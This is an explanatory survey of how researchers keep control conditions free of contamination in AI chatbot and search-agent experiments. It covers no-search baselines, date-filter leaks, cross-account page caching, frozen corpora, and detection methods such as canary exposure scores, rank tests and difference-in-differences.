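A no-search control works only if the model doesn't already have the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by giving six models questions from the browsing benchmark BrowseComp without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest rate, answered 20.4%.

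These figures are generous because they count a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. If MiniMax M2.5 answered each of those questions correctly only once, its average score per attempt was about 11%. Even 11% is high for a test of searching.

A model can answer test questions correctly without search even if it has never read the test, since it may know the underlying facts from ordinary reading. A team measuring what search adds should leave that knowledge in the control, because the model can use it unaided. Answers memorised from a leaked copy of the test should be excluded, but they raise the score in the same way, so the score alone can't distinguish them from general knowledge. Invented material mostly avoids this problem, because a model can't learn a made-up claim, such as that torvenosis began in piano tuners, from general reading.

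A team could instead leave search on and remove every page that supports the answer. LiveBrowseComp did this with a fixed collection of documents, and the average score of the six models in that test fell from 26.1% with no search to 6.2%, again counting a question as correct if at least one of four attempts succeeded. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but didn't support the answer, and these may have led the models away from answers they already knew.

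The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the control. An agent that scored 70% with the full collection would appear to gain 44 points against one control and 64 against the other. The no-search control compares searching with not searching, while the other compares a search that can succeed with one that can't.

The LiveBrowseComp team wrote 335 new questions to get a no-search control that lacks the answers. Each question depends on something published in the 90 days before the team built the set, such as a software vulnerability, a sports result or an earthquake. The team left out widely reported events, which companies may add to a model within days, and facts that might still change. Tan and colleagues warn that recent publication alone doesn't make a test clean. One reason is that older pages may contain the same information, so LiveBrowseComp's reviewers looked for such pages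 and dropped a question if they could replace all its recent sources with older ones.

Without tools, all 11 models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search they scored between 28% and 43%, which was 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores (the paper's abstract gives 25 to 40). Human testers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new set doesn't seem to be harder. Much of the drop probably occurred because the models could no longer rely on what they already knew. Some of it could also come from the agents' search tools, if they are worse than a person with a browser at finding new and obscure pages.

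The new questions will also become outdated, because they are on Hugging Face and later models will learn the facts behind them. Each generation of models therefore needs a new set.

Researchers often rely on a model's reported knowledge cutoff to decide whether its training data could include an event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these dates are only a guideline. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November, although that date only became public on 8 November. They admit that the answer could have been a guess, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

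A chatbot's hidden instructions can also contain news from after the model's training cutoff. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date as the limit, since its training is complete by then. The instructions can still change after release, so a control also needs to keep them fixed.

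### Blocked sites

Blocking sites works only if the team knows every place where the test appears. A list of permitted sites is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes unknown copies by default, but it also cuts the agent off from most of the legitimate sources it might have used.

A team may also try to block AI systems from its own website, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two websites, asked AI services about the pages, and checked the server logs for the services' requests. Anthropic's system had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it. The researchers found no such request from xAI either, but its system presents itself as an ordinary browser, so they couldn't have recognized one.

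The robots.txt file on both test sites allowed every visitor, so there was no ban for any service to break. But a system that never reads the file can't follow it, and OpenAI says in its documentation that for pages fetched at a user's request, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Blocking by name or address won't reliably stop xAI, whose requests came from 7,774 addresses on more than a thousand networks. Even with Anthropic, a new rule could take about an hour to work, because its system reuses its copy of the file for that long.

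A control page that must stay unread needs a password or should be kept offline. Adding a password later doesn't delete copies that a service has already stored.

### Date limits

A date limit works if a page's date shows when all its content was written.

Most of the evidence on these leaks comes from forecasting. To test a model's predictions without waiting for events to happen, researchers take questions that have already been settled, hide everything published after a past date, and ask the model to predict the outcome. This is called a backtest, and it is invalid if the model can see a page that reveals the outcome.

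*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The cutoff was the day each question opened. About a third of the 73,000 retrieved pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave the answer outright. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 documents.

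The later information got through in several ways:

- Some sites had added to old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Newer material appeared around old articles. A 2016 article carried a link to a related story about a launch in December 2023.
- Some dates were wrong. A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A missing event could also give the answer away. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which settled whether there would be one by 2024.

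Older date limits leaked more. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the limit was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. A control with a fixed date limit will therefore probably leak more each year as more old pages change.

El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how the leaks affected forecasts. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A model scored 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer. The difference exaggerates the usual effect of leaks, because all 93 questions in the comparison had at least one page with the answer. The model also read only the leaking pages, about five per question, whereas a real search would have included many more clean ones.

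In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made a more realistic comparison. They began recording in September 2026 what four commercial search services returned for questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After 60 of these questions had been settled, they repeated two of the original searches for each, with and without the services' date filters. The table omits Parallel, the fourth service, because its date filter could exclude only older pages.

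| Search service | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, filter on | Brier score, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

The same model scored 0.224 with the Tavily results recorded before the outcomes. So the filters on Tavily and Exa let through enough information to improve its forecasts substantially, while the difference for Serper could be due to chance. These events were at most a couple of months old, so even a recent date limit can leak. The method raises some false alarms, as the judge, again a language model, marked the outcome as revealed in 10% of the original recordings, mostly because it made a mistake or the deciding fact was already public.

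Exa's filter failed largely because it let through pages without a date, which made up 61% of its results. Rejecting all undated pages would discard too much of the full ForecastGym collection, since only 37% of its documents had a date.

A correctly dated page can still leak later information through its ranking in search results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, and got pages about US politics, including an article on the Electoral College. Few people would have connected that date with the Electoral College before the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The article itself may contain nothing new, but today's search engine selected it using information about later events.

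The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. A model could therefore deduce the answer from the fact that the researchers already have it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset could be answered without forecasting for this kind of reason. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions that would be resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

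One option is to check the content of pages as well as their dates. *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses a strict filter that also drops speculation about events after the date limit. In a sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter, a language model found 137 leaks, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no others in 1,000 of the remaining results.

That is a large improvement on a third of all pages, but an agent reads many pages. If it read 50 results per question and the leaks fell at random, about half the questions would still have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share of affected questions smaller. Paleka and colleagues also point out that removing an updated page removes its original content too. If that content pointed towards the wrong outcome, the model avoids a misleading source that a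 forecaster at the time would have read, and its forecasts look better than they should.

The ForecastGym recordings avoid these problems because a search result saved before an event can't reveal the outcome or be ranked according to it. The disease team could do the same by searching for both names, saving the results before it publishes anything, and giving them to any later model. But a later model might have searched for something else, and nobody can go back and record what it would have found. The choice of search service also matters, since four in five of the addresses in the ForecastGym record came from only one of the four services.

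### Separate accounts

A team might ask its control questions from a new account, so that nothing the chatbot read for the exposed condition carries over. This assumes the service doesn't use pages it fetched for one customer to answer another's questions.

Chen and colleagues tested the assumption between September and November 2026. They marked each test page with long codes that no model could guess or know from training. They calculated each code from a secret and the page's identity and version, so a correct code in an answer showed that the service had read that version of that page.

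The code alone doesn't show when the service read the page, or for whom, so the researchers asked about each page twice. They first asked for one code, which made the service fetch the page. Some minutes later, they used another account to ask for a different code on the same page. The first answer hadn't included that code, so the service couldn't produce it by repeating that answer. If the second answer was correct and the server had received no new request, the service must have kept a copy of the page.

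OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages across accounts in every completed trial of their APIs. They also reused them when the second question went to a different model or came from another country. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused the page across logins in all three runs, and Grok did in two of three. Gemini reused pages only within a login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

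The stored copies can be out of date. When the researchers changed a page and asked about it again, OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated ones for a day or more. For public counters that only rise, such as the latest item number on Hacker News, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Google's were almost always current.

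This can ruin an experiment that uses one address for both conditions. Suppose the disease team puts the dalvenosis page at an address, asks a chatbot to read it, and records whether the chatbot treats the disease as real. An hour later the team replaces the page with one that doesn't mention dalvenosis and asks the same question from a new account. If the chatbot received the right page each time, it would treat dalvenosis as real in 60% of the exposed answers and 20% of the control answers.

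| Control answers based on the old page | Exposed condition | Control condition | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 60% | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| All | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The last row shows what the team should expect from a service that keeps its copy for a day. The middle row uses a figure from OpenAI, whose system fetched the new version of a page but still answered from the old one in about 60% of follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the system answers from its stored copy and uses the new fetch only to refresh that copy for the next question. The team's server log would show a request for the control page, so the team could easily conclude that the chatbot had read it.

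Reversing the order gives the same measured effect of 16 points. If the control page comes first, 60% of the exposed answers are based on the page without dalvenosis, which lowers the exposed rate to 36%.

Each condition therefore needs its own address, and the service must treat the two addresses as different pages. Adding a random tag after a question mark made all three companies treat the address as a new page. Adding a section marker after a hash sign did not, nor did reordering the items after the question mark. Anthropic also ignored a tag of the kind marketers use to track visitors. Completely different file names avoid most of these problems, but they must not reveal which condition a page belongs to.

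The team should also put each page online before first asking about its address, because services cache failures as well as pages. After a page returned an error, Anthropic's service didn't try it again for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours, even though the researchers had repaired the page. Asking about an empty address in a "before" round could therefore make the page unavailable later in the exposed condition.

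Websites can instruct visitors not to store a page, but this offers little protection. OpenAI and xAI behaved the same under all 19 settings the researchers tried. Anthropic began to obey the strictest instruction on the test sites in mid-October, though not consistently elsewhere. Its API also lets developers ask for a fresh copy, an option the researchers didn't find at OpenAI or xAI.

Both test sites were new, and services may treat established sites differently. The questions also named the page to read. A chatbot that searches for itself could find the exposed page while answering a control question, even if the pages have separate addresses. The pages then also need different invented names, such as dalvenosis and torvenosis.

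### People without AI

A human control group that has only the internet may no longer be clean, because using the internet can now involve AI. Chen and colleagues note that search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and that few people go on to the sources. Someone in the control group can therefore get an AI answer by typing a question into an ordinary search box.

Suppose 50% of people can complete a task with a chatbot and 30% can with a web without AI. If AI summaries in search results give everyone in the control group half the benefit of the chatbot, the control rate rises to 40%, and the measured effect falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

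Telling participants not to use AI won't keep them from seeing AI summaries, because search pages show the summaries without being asked. The team has to either supply a search page without summaries or remove them in the browser, and also block chatbot sites. Screen recordings would show whether any summaries still appeared.

The summaries contaminate the control if the study is measuring what AI adds in total, but they belong in it if the study is measuring what a chatbot adds to the web as people now use it. Readers can't tell which effect a trial measured if its report says only "internet access".

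The problem can also affect human comparisons in studies of AI agents. LiveBrowseComp's human testers used web search, and their similar results on LiveBrowseComp and BrowseComp are the main evidence that the two benchmarks are equally hard. BrowseComp is older and copies of its answers are online, so any leaked answers or AI summaries would probably have helped the testers more on BrowseComp. Without that help, they would have solved fewer than 30% of its questions, which would make LiveBrowseComp the easier benchmark and the models' lower scores on it even more striking.

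### A frozen collection of documents

Researchers can have agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of a restricted version of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for questions from BrowseComp. According to *CORE* (2026), the benchmark has 830 questions, and agents can search only its 100,195 web documents. Some of these documents support the answers, and others only look relevant.

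The main purpose of *BrowseComp-Plus* was to make comparisons fairer, since live search services change over time and researchers can't see what they search. *BrowseComp-Plus* keeps the documents fixed, so researchers can change one part of a system and measure the effect. GPT-5, for example, scored 55.9% with a simple keyword search and 70.1% with a more advanced search method.

A fixed collection also makes a good control because the team decides what it contains. The disease team could make two copies of a collection and add the dalvenosis page to only one. An agent searching the other copy couldn't find the page on a forum, in a news report or in another customer's stored results. The LiveBrowseComp team used BrowseComp-Plus as this kind of control by removing the documents that supported the answers, which it couldn't have done on the live web.

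*CAFE* (2026) points out that live search is closer to real browsing conditions than a fixed collection is. A fixed collection can show what an agent does with the dalvenosis page when the collection includes it, but it can't show whether ChatGPT or Perplexity would find a new blog post among billions of pages. The BrowseComp-Plus collection is also small, with about 120 documents per question, and its documents were chosen with the questions in mind.

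A larger variant addresses that last weakness by using about 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers built for a different purpose. It keeps a question only if those documents support every step towards the answer. This makes the search more realistic, but it favours questions that the collection covers.

Freezing the documents doesn't stop a model from answering with what it learned in training. In the LiveBrowseComp tests, models answered between 20% and 44% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without any documents. A team using a frozen collection therefore still needs a run with search switched off, or material the model can't have learned.

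## Detecting that a control has been exposed

When the control rate for torvenosis rises, the page may have leaked or the chatbot may have changed. The team needs direct evidence of exposure to tell which happened, and the evidence it can get depends on how much of the system it can inspect. A developer can search its own training data, while an outside team may be limited to the chatbot's search records, the probabilities it assigns to words, or its answers alone.

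### Searching the training data

A team that has the training data can search it for its control items directly. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine that counts exact matches in 46 terabytes of web text, usually within seconds. To check a test question, they cut it into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculate the share that appear anywhere in the text. They call the question clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

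In one large training collection, DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, were dirty. Humanity's Last Exam had no dirty questions in any collection. The result can depend heavily on which text the team searches. For the reading benchmark SQuAD, 2.7% of passages were dirty in one snapshot of Common Crawl from early 2025, and 33% in the next. Companies seldom publish their training data, so an outside team usually has to search a public collection. A match there shows that developers could have picked up the page, but finding no match doesn't rule out that the page is in their training data.

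Matches also need to be read before they are counted as contamination. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty questions from DCLM-baseline. In 82.6% of cases, the question and its answer appeared together in the benchmark's own wording. In 10.9%, the answer was missing. Another 1% were coincidental matches with very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appeared in an unrelated dialogue.

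The search is exact and case-sensitive, so it misses paraphrases. Changing a single letter prevents a match on every 50-character piece that contains it. If a newspaper retold the torvenosis page and changed one word in every 50 characters, no piece would match and the page would count as clean, even though a model trained on the article would have been trained on everything the page says.

Invented material is easier to find, because an article about torvenosis will probably use the name even if it rewords everything else. The word doesn't otherwise exist, so searching for it in lowercase and with a capital T is enough to find those articles. These searches miss an article that mentions only "the piano tuner hoax" or spells the name in another alphabet, so the team should also search for the marker and the title of its own paper.

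### Search records and server logs

For search-time contamination, the best evidence is a record of what the chatbot retrieved. Some systems log every query, the links returned and the pages the chatbot opened. The team can search that log for the control's name and marker, much as Wang and colleagues' detectors look for benchmark questions. The team should save the text of each page straight away, because a page that mentions torvenosis today may not have done so when the chatbot read it. The share of control runs with a confirmed match directly estimates the leak rate, *c*, but the estimate will be too low if the log is incomplete.

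If a control page is online but meant to stay unread, the team can also check its server logs for requests. A visit from an AI company's crawler is a warning, although it doesn't prove that the page reached a model. The page may have been exposed even if the logs show no such visits, because someone could have copied it to another forum, a service could answer from a stored copy, or the team could mistake a visit from xAI's browser-like system for a person's.

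### The canary exposure score

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. An evaluator who can see those probabilities may detect a memory that is too weak to appear in the model's answers.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this into a score. They chose a nine-digit number at random and added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the training data of a small model. They then compared the probability the trained model gave this sentence with the probabilities for every other nine-digit number. The planted number came first out of a billion. The exposure score is:

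exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A number that ranks first out of a million scores 19.93 bits, because log₂ 1 is 0. One that ranks 1,000th scores 9.97, and one in the middle scores 1. If the model has never been exposed to the number, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of scoring at least *b* bits by chance is about 2⁻ᵇ, or roughly one in a thousand for ten bits.

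The disease team could use this by putting a random six-digit case number on the torvenosis page. If the page leaks into training, that number should move towards the top of the million possible numbers. "Piano tuners" is a much weaker test, because one of eight equally likely occupations can score at most 3 bits.

According to *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023), exposure scores can be especially confusing when researchers combine several canaries. An unexposed model averages about 1.44 bits, not zero. If one canary out of 20 leaks completely and scores 19.93 while the rest stay at that average, the overall mean is only 2.4. This looks like a slight leak of all 20 canaries, so a team should report each score separately.

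The number of copies needed for a visible score depends on how much other training data there is. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Among about a billion training sequences, a canary that appeared 10,000 times scored only 10 bits, and one that appeared once left no sign. In a small translation model with 100,000 training sentences, a single copy scored about 10 bits. In both cases the canary made up roughly one in 100,000 training examples. The models differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a single torvenosis page in a commercial chatbot's training data would probably not produce a visible score.

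### Ranking an item against its siblings

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a model was trained on a given text. The strongest methods require training extra models for comparison. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) addresses the more realistic case of an auditor who has one deployed model and can't train others.

An auditor testing whether a model was trained on a text can't observe how the same model would have behaved without that training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this makes the false-alarm rate of most of these tests impossible to know. They also describe a design that avoids the problem, in which a team writes a set of interchangeable items, publishes one chosen at random, and later ranks all of them by the probability the model assigns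 them.

Suppose the team writes 20 pages, publishes one chosen at random, and later finds that the model ranks that page first. If the model had no exposure to the page, the chance of this was 1 in 20, so p = 0.05. With 1,000 pages, the same result would give p = 0.001. More generally, if the team decides beforehand to count any rank of *k* or better among *N* items as a detection, the false-alarm rate is at most *k*/*N*, because only *k* items can occupy the top *k* places and the draw picks one of them with probability *k*/*N*. The team doesn't need to know anything about the training data. The test also remains valid if the model tends to rank one of the names highly for unrelated reasons, because the published page was chosen at random.

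The 19 unpublished pages are controls, and the test loses power if they leak. The next table covers the case where the model has been exposed to the published page and, just as thoroughly, to some of the unpublished ones, so that these pages take the top ranks in random order.

| Leaked siblings, out of 19 | Chance that the published page ranks first | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05 |
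| 1 | 50% | 0.075 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.525 |

In the last row, the model has read every page, yet the result looks just like that of a model that has read none, because the control is contaminated too. A larger set doesn't help if the same share leaks. With 1,000 items and a fifth of the siblings leaked, the published page would rank about 100th on average, for a p-value of around 0.1.

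To test whether torvenosis itself has leaked, the team needs counterparts to compare it with. The 999,999 case numbers it left off the page are ideal because they were never used, so there is no page about them to leak.

Zhang and colleagues also object to siblings because publishing a page can influence what other people write, so a model may come to favour the published item without ever training on the page. That would be a false alarm for an author trying to prove in court that a company used the page, but for a control it is usually a correct detection, because a report about the withheld page also counts as exposure.

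### Comparison sets that differ in date or style

The rank test works because chance decides which item goes online. Many membership studies have instead compared old texts that were probably in the model's training data with newer ones that can't have been. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to sort the texts in eight such comparison sets without querying any model, and did better than the best published membership test on all eight.

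One set consisted of Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and events after the start of 2023. With false alarms held to 5%, the best published test identified 43.2% of the old pages. Checking the dates in each text identified 52.3%, and a program that used only which words occurred identified 94.7%. Even scientific papers dated one month apart differed slightly in wording. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a label from a conference template.

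The disease team would make the same mistake if it stopped trusting its old controls and wrote 50 new ones a year later with a newer chatbot. The new names might sound more medical than torvenosis, or less. The model would then respond differently to the two sets even if nothing had leaked, and the team could wrongly conclude that the old controls had been exposed.

A model that can't have been exposed to the controls can serve as a baseline. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same comparison on such a "blind" model and counts only the suspect model's excess accuracy as evidence. If the suspect model separates old controls from new ones 75% of the time and the blind model does so 70% of the time, only the 5-point difference is evidence of a leak.

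Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, make a similar correction item by item. They take the log probability of a text after a round of training and subtract its log probability before that round, to account for some texts being more predictable than others. They also draw both the 3,000 canaries they insert and the 3,000 they leave out from the same source. The correction needs a copy of the model from before the exposure. For an outside team, the closest substitute may be an earlier version of the same open model.

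Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, checked whether the private details they added to the training data were comparable to those they left out. The two sets didn't differ significantly in length or in the mix of email addresses and phone numbers. This check is worth doing, but it covers only the properties measured. Choosing at random which details to add also protects against differences in unmeasured properties, apart from chance imbalances.

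### The order of the items

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) test for exposure using the order in which a benchmark lists its questions, without comparison items. If that order is arbitrary, an unexposed model should assign it no higher probability on average than a shuffled order, whereas a model trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability. The shuffled lists serve as the control and are very unlikely to have leaked, because the team generates them afresh.

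The simplest version of the test compares the published order with shuffled ones. With 99 shuffles, for example, the p-value can be no lower than 0.01. Oren and colleagues get much smaller p-values by cutting the list into about 50 blocks. In each block, they measure how far the published order scores above the average shuffle, and then they test whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

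Oren and colleagues measured how many copies of a question set must be in the training data for their test to detect it. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten question sets, most with about 1,000 questions each. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected every set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values below one in ten billion. In further runs, the threshold was about four copies. Across four public models and eight benchmarks, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Oren and colleagues consider this borderline because they ran about 30 tests.

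The test's protection against false alarms is mathematical, so it should hold for newer models as long as the list's order is arbitrary. The threshold of four copies is less certain because it comes from one small model. The test also needs the probability that the model assigns to a long text supplied by the evaluator, so it can't be used on a chatbot that returns only answers. It detects a list only if the model was trained on a nearly word-for-word copy.

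A team that prints its controls in random order in an appendix could later use the test to check whether a model has learned the appendix. A list of 100 disease names may be too short, though, because the smallest set in the experiment had 500 questions.

### How many copies recent audits need

A model's probabilities may not show that it was trained on an ordinary text if the training data contained only a few copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a standard test comparing the model's predictions on training text and other text gave no meaningful signal when the training text was repeated only a few times.

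Noor and colleagues tested when models reproduce details planted in their training data. They fine-tuned four small models on records containing email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text leading up to a detail and checked whether it produced the detail. At ten copies, Gemma 2 produced 88.1% of the details and Llama 3.2 produced 64.4%. Gemma 3 produced almost none at ten copies but 61.7% at 50. In a separate experiment, Gemma 2 produced none of 50 details at one copy, 36% of the same details at five and 90% at ten. A marker's absence from one chatbot's answers is therefore poor evidence about another chatbot, even if both had the same exposure.

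The exposure score only roughly predicted which details a model would reproduce. In a pair of details where the model reproduced only one, that one had the higher score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Calibrating a test by planting canaries at known doses has a serious problem, because a canary's score can depend on how often the other canaries appear. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on emails containing secret four-digit codes. Codes that appeared twice scored well above chance when other codes appeared up to 64 times, but their scores fell back to chance when every code appeared only twice.

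The planted canaries can thus make a rare item easier to detect. Even if a team can detect a canary that appeared twice in its calibration run, it can't conclude that a control with no signal appeared less than twice. Codes that appeared a few times very late in training could also outscore codes that appeared far more often earlier. Both studies concern fine-tuning, where a canary makes up a much larger share of the text than a web page does in a chatbot's main training data.

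### Comparing disclosed and undisclosed items

An outside team that can see only a chatbot's answers has to infer exposure from changes in those answers. It can ask the same questions at regular intervals, with the same wording and search settings, and check whether the answers change differently for items that have become public than for items that haven't.

For example, the team with 200 diseases has 100 controls that it never published. It prints 50 of them in its paper, chosen at random, and keeps the other 50 out of print. It records answers about all 100 just before the paper appears and again six months later:

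| Control diseases | Treated as real before | Treated as real after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in the paper | 5% | 18% | +13 points |
| Still undisclosed | 5% | 9% | +4 points |

The difference-in-differences, 13 − 4, puts the effect of disclosure at 9 points.

The team can also use the average rise to estimate roughly what share of the printed controls has leaked. If the chatbot treats a fully exposed disease as real in 60% of answers and an unexposed one in 9%, exposure raises the rate for that disease by 51 points. An average rise of 9 points across the printed controls then means that about 18% of them have leaked. This estimate assumes that the pages the chatbot received didn't say the diseases were invented, since pages that did would offset the rise.

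The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If the changes for individual diseases have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group contains 50 diseases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the confidence interval around an effect of 9 points only just excludes zero.

For a chatbot released after the paper, the team has only the "after" round, but it can still compare the two groups because it chose at random which diseases to print. Neither comparison can detect a change that affects both groups, such as a model learning from the paper to recognise "-venosis" names. A third group of undisclosed diseases with an unrelated style of name would help reveal such a change.

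### No hits in 300 questions

Suppose the team asks 300 questions about its controls and no answer contains a marker. The true rate of answers with a marker, *r*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing none in 300 independent answers is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

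The calculation fails if all 300 answers come from asking about torvenosis. Those answers would show that this chatbot rarely mentions piano tuners when asked about torvenosis, but they are evidence about only one control. If the chatbot doesn't have the torvenosis page, repeating the question won't change that, and it won't reveal whether another control has leaked.

Asking 100 questions about each of three diseases is not much better. If answers about the same disease have a correlation of 0.5, the rule for grouped samples makes the 300 answers equivalent to only about six independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 1% to roughly 40%.

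To bound the leak rate, the team should count diseases. If it checks 20 control diseases and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could be as high as 14%, even if the check never misses a leak. If the check catches only half of all leaks, the bound doubles to 28%. Both figures assume that controls leak independently, but a single published appendix could expose all 20.

Repeated questions help the team detect that a particular disease has leaked. At the 4.7% marker rate that Liu and colleagues found for an invented product, the chance of seeing at least one marker would be 62% with 20 questions and 94% with 60, if the answers varied independently. In practice, answers vary less than that, so the team would need more questions.

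In a larger audit, Noor and colleagues trained four models with a method that adds random noise to protect privacy, and the models reproduced none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts. Dividing three by 9,600 gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on the reproduction rate. But the attempts covered only 800 different details, each tried on four models with three training runs per model. Using 800 as the sample size raises the bound to about 0.4%. Noor and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't prove that extraction is impossible, since a better way of asking might succeed.

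### Leaks that each method misses

Which method works depends on how the control leaked. The table takes five ways in which torvenosis could reach a chatbot.

| Leak | Likely to reveal it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One exact copy of the page enters the training data | Text search | Exposure score, rank test, order test, questions about the disease |
| Many news reports retell the page in their own words and enter the training data | Search for the name; exposure score, if the reports repeat the case number | Search for 50-character pieces, order test |
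| The chatbot opens a copy on a forum during the test | Record of retrieved pages | The team's server log, search of the training data, probabilities measured with search off |
| The chatbot finds a post calling torvenosis a hoax, with no other details | Record of retrieved pages; a fall in the rate at which it treats the disease as real | Counts of markers, exposure score |
| A model learns from the team's protocol that its diseases end in "-venosis" | Search of the training data for the protocol; comparison with names in another style | Search for "torvenosis", rank test, difference-in-differences |

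## Private canaries and held-back controls

The methods so far rely on traces that a leak happens to leave. A team can make leaks easier to spot by adding a distinctive marker to its material beforehand. Many benchmarks already do this with a public canary string, but that string is meant for published tests, so a control that is supposed to stay unpublished needs a different marker.

### The BIG-bench string

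BIG-bench is a collection of language tasks from 2022 whose files carry a fixed string of hexadecimal characters. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that developers were meant to filter out every document containing the string, so that scores measured skill and not memory. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own strings, so that developers who had never heard of those benchmarks would still filter them out. Outsiders can also use the string to check for contamination. Nobody could guess it, so a model that recites it with search switched off must have learned it from text that got past the filters.

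The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the filter works only if developers know about the string and act on it. Developers have not done this reliably. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's statement that BIG-bench examples leaked into GPT-4's training. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce the string, and that GPT-4 also reproduced large pieces of code from four of the 19 tasks tested. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, reproduce the string too.

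A model can learn to recite the canary string without reading any test questions, because people also paste the string into blog posts about evaluation. The post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the recital that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, while *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* concludes only that Google doesn't filter on the string aggressively enough. Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company doesn't filter on it at all. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google instead searches for the text of benchmark questions, which also catches copies without the string, though he would prefer to do both. GPT-4's recall of the task code is much better evidence of contamination than its recall of the string.

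For a control, the string is at most a secondary safeguard. It can't show which items leaked, and filtering training data doesn't stop a chatbot from finding pages by searching. Adding it to the torvenosis page takes almost no effort and may help if that page becomes public. The team should leave it off the dalvenosis page, because a developer who respected it would remove the exposure the experiment is meant to test.

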